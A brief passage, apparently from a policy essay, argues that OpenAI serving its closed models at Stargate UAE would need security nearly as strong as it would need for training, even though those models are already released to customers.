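OpenAI's plans for Stargate UAE fall between these two cases. If OpenAI serves its closed models there, it will need security nearly as strong as it would need for training, even though it has already released those models to customers.
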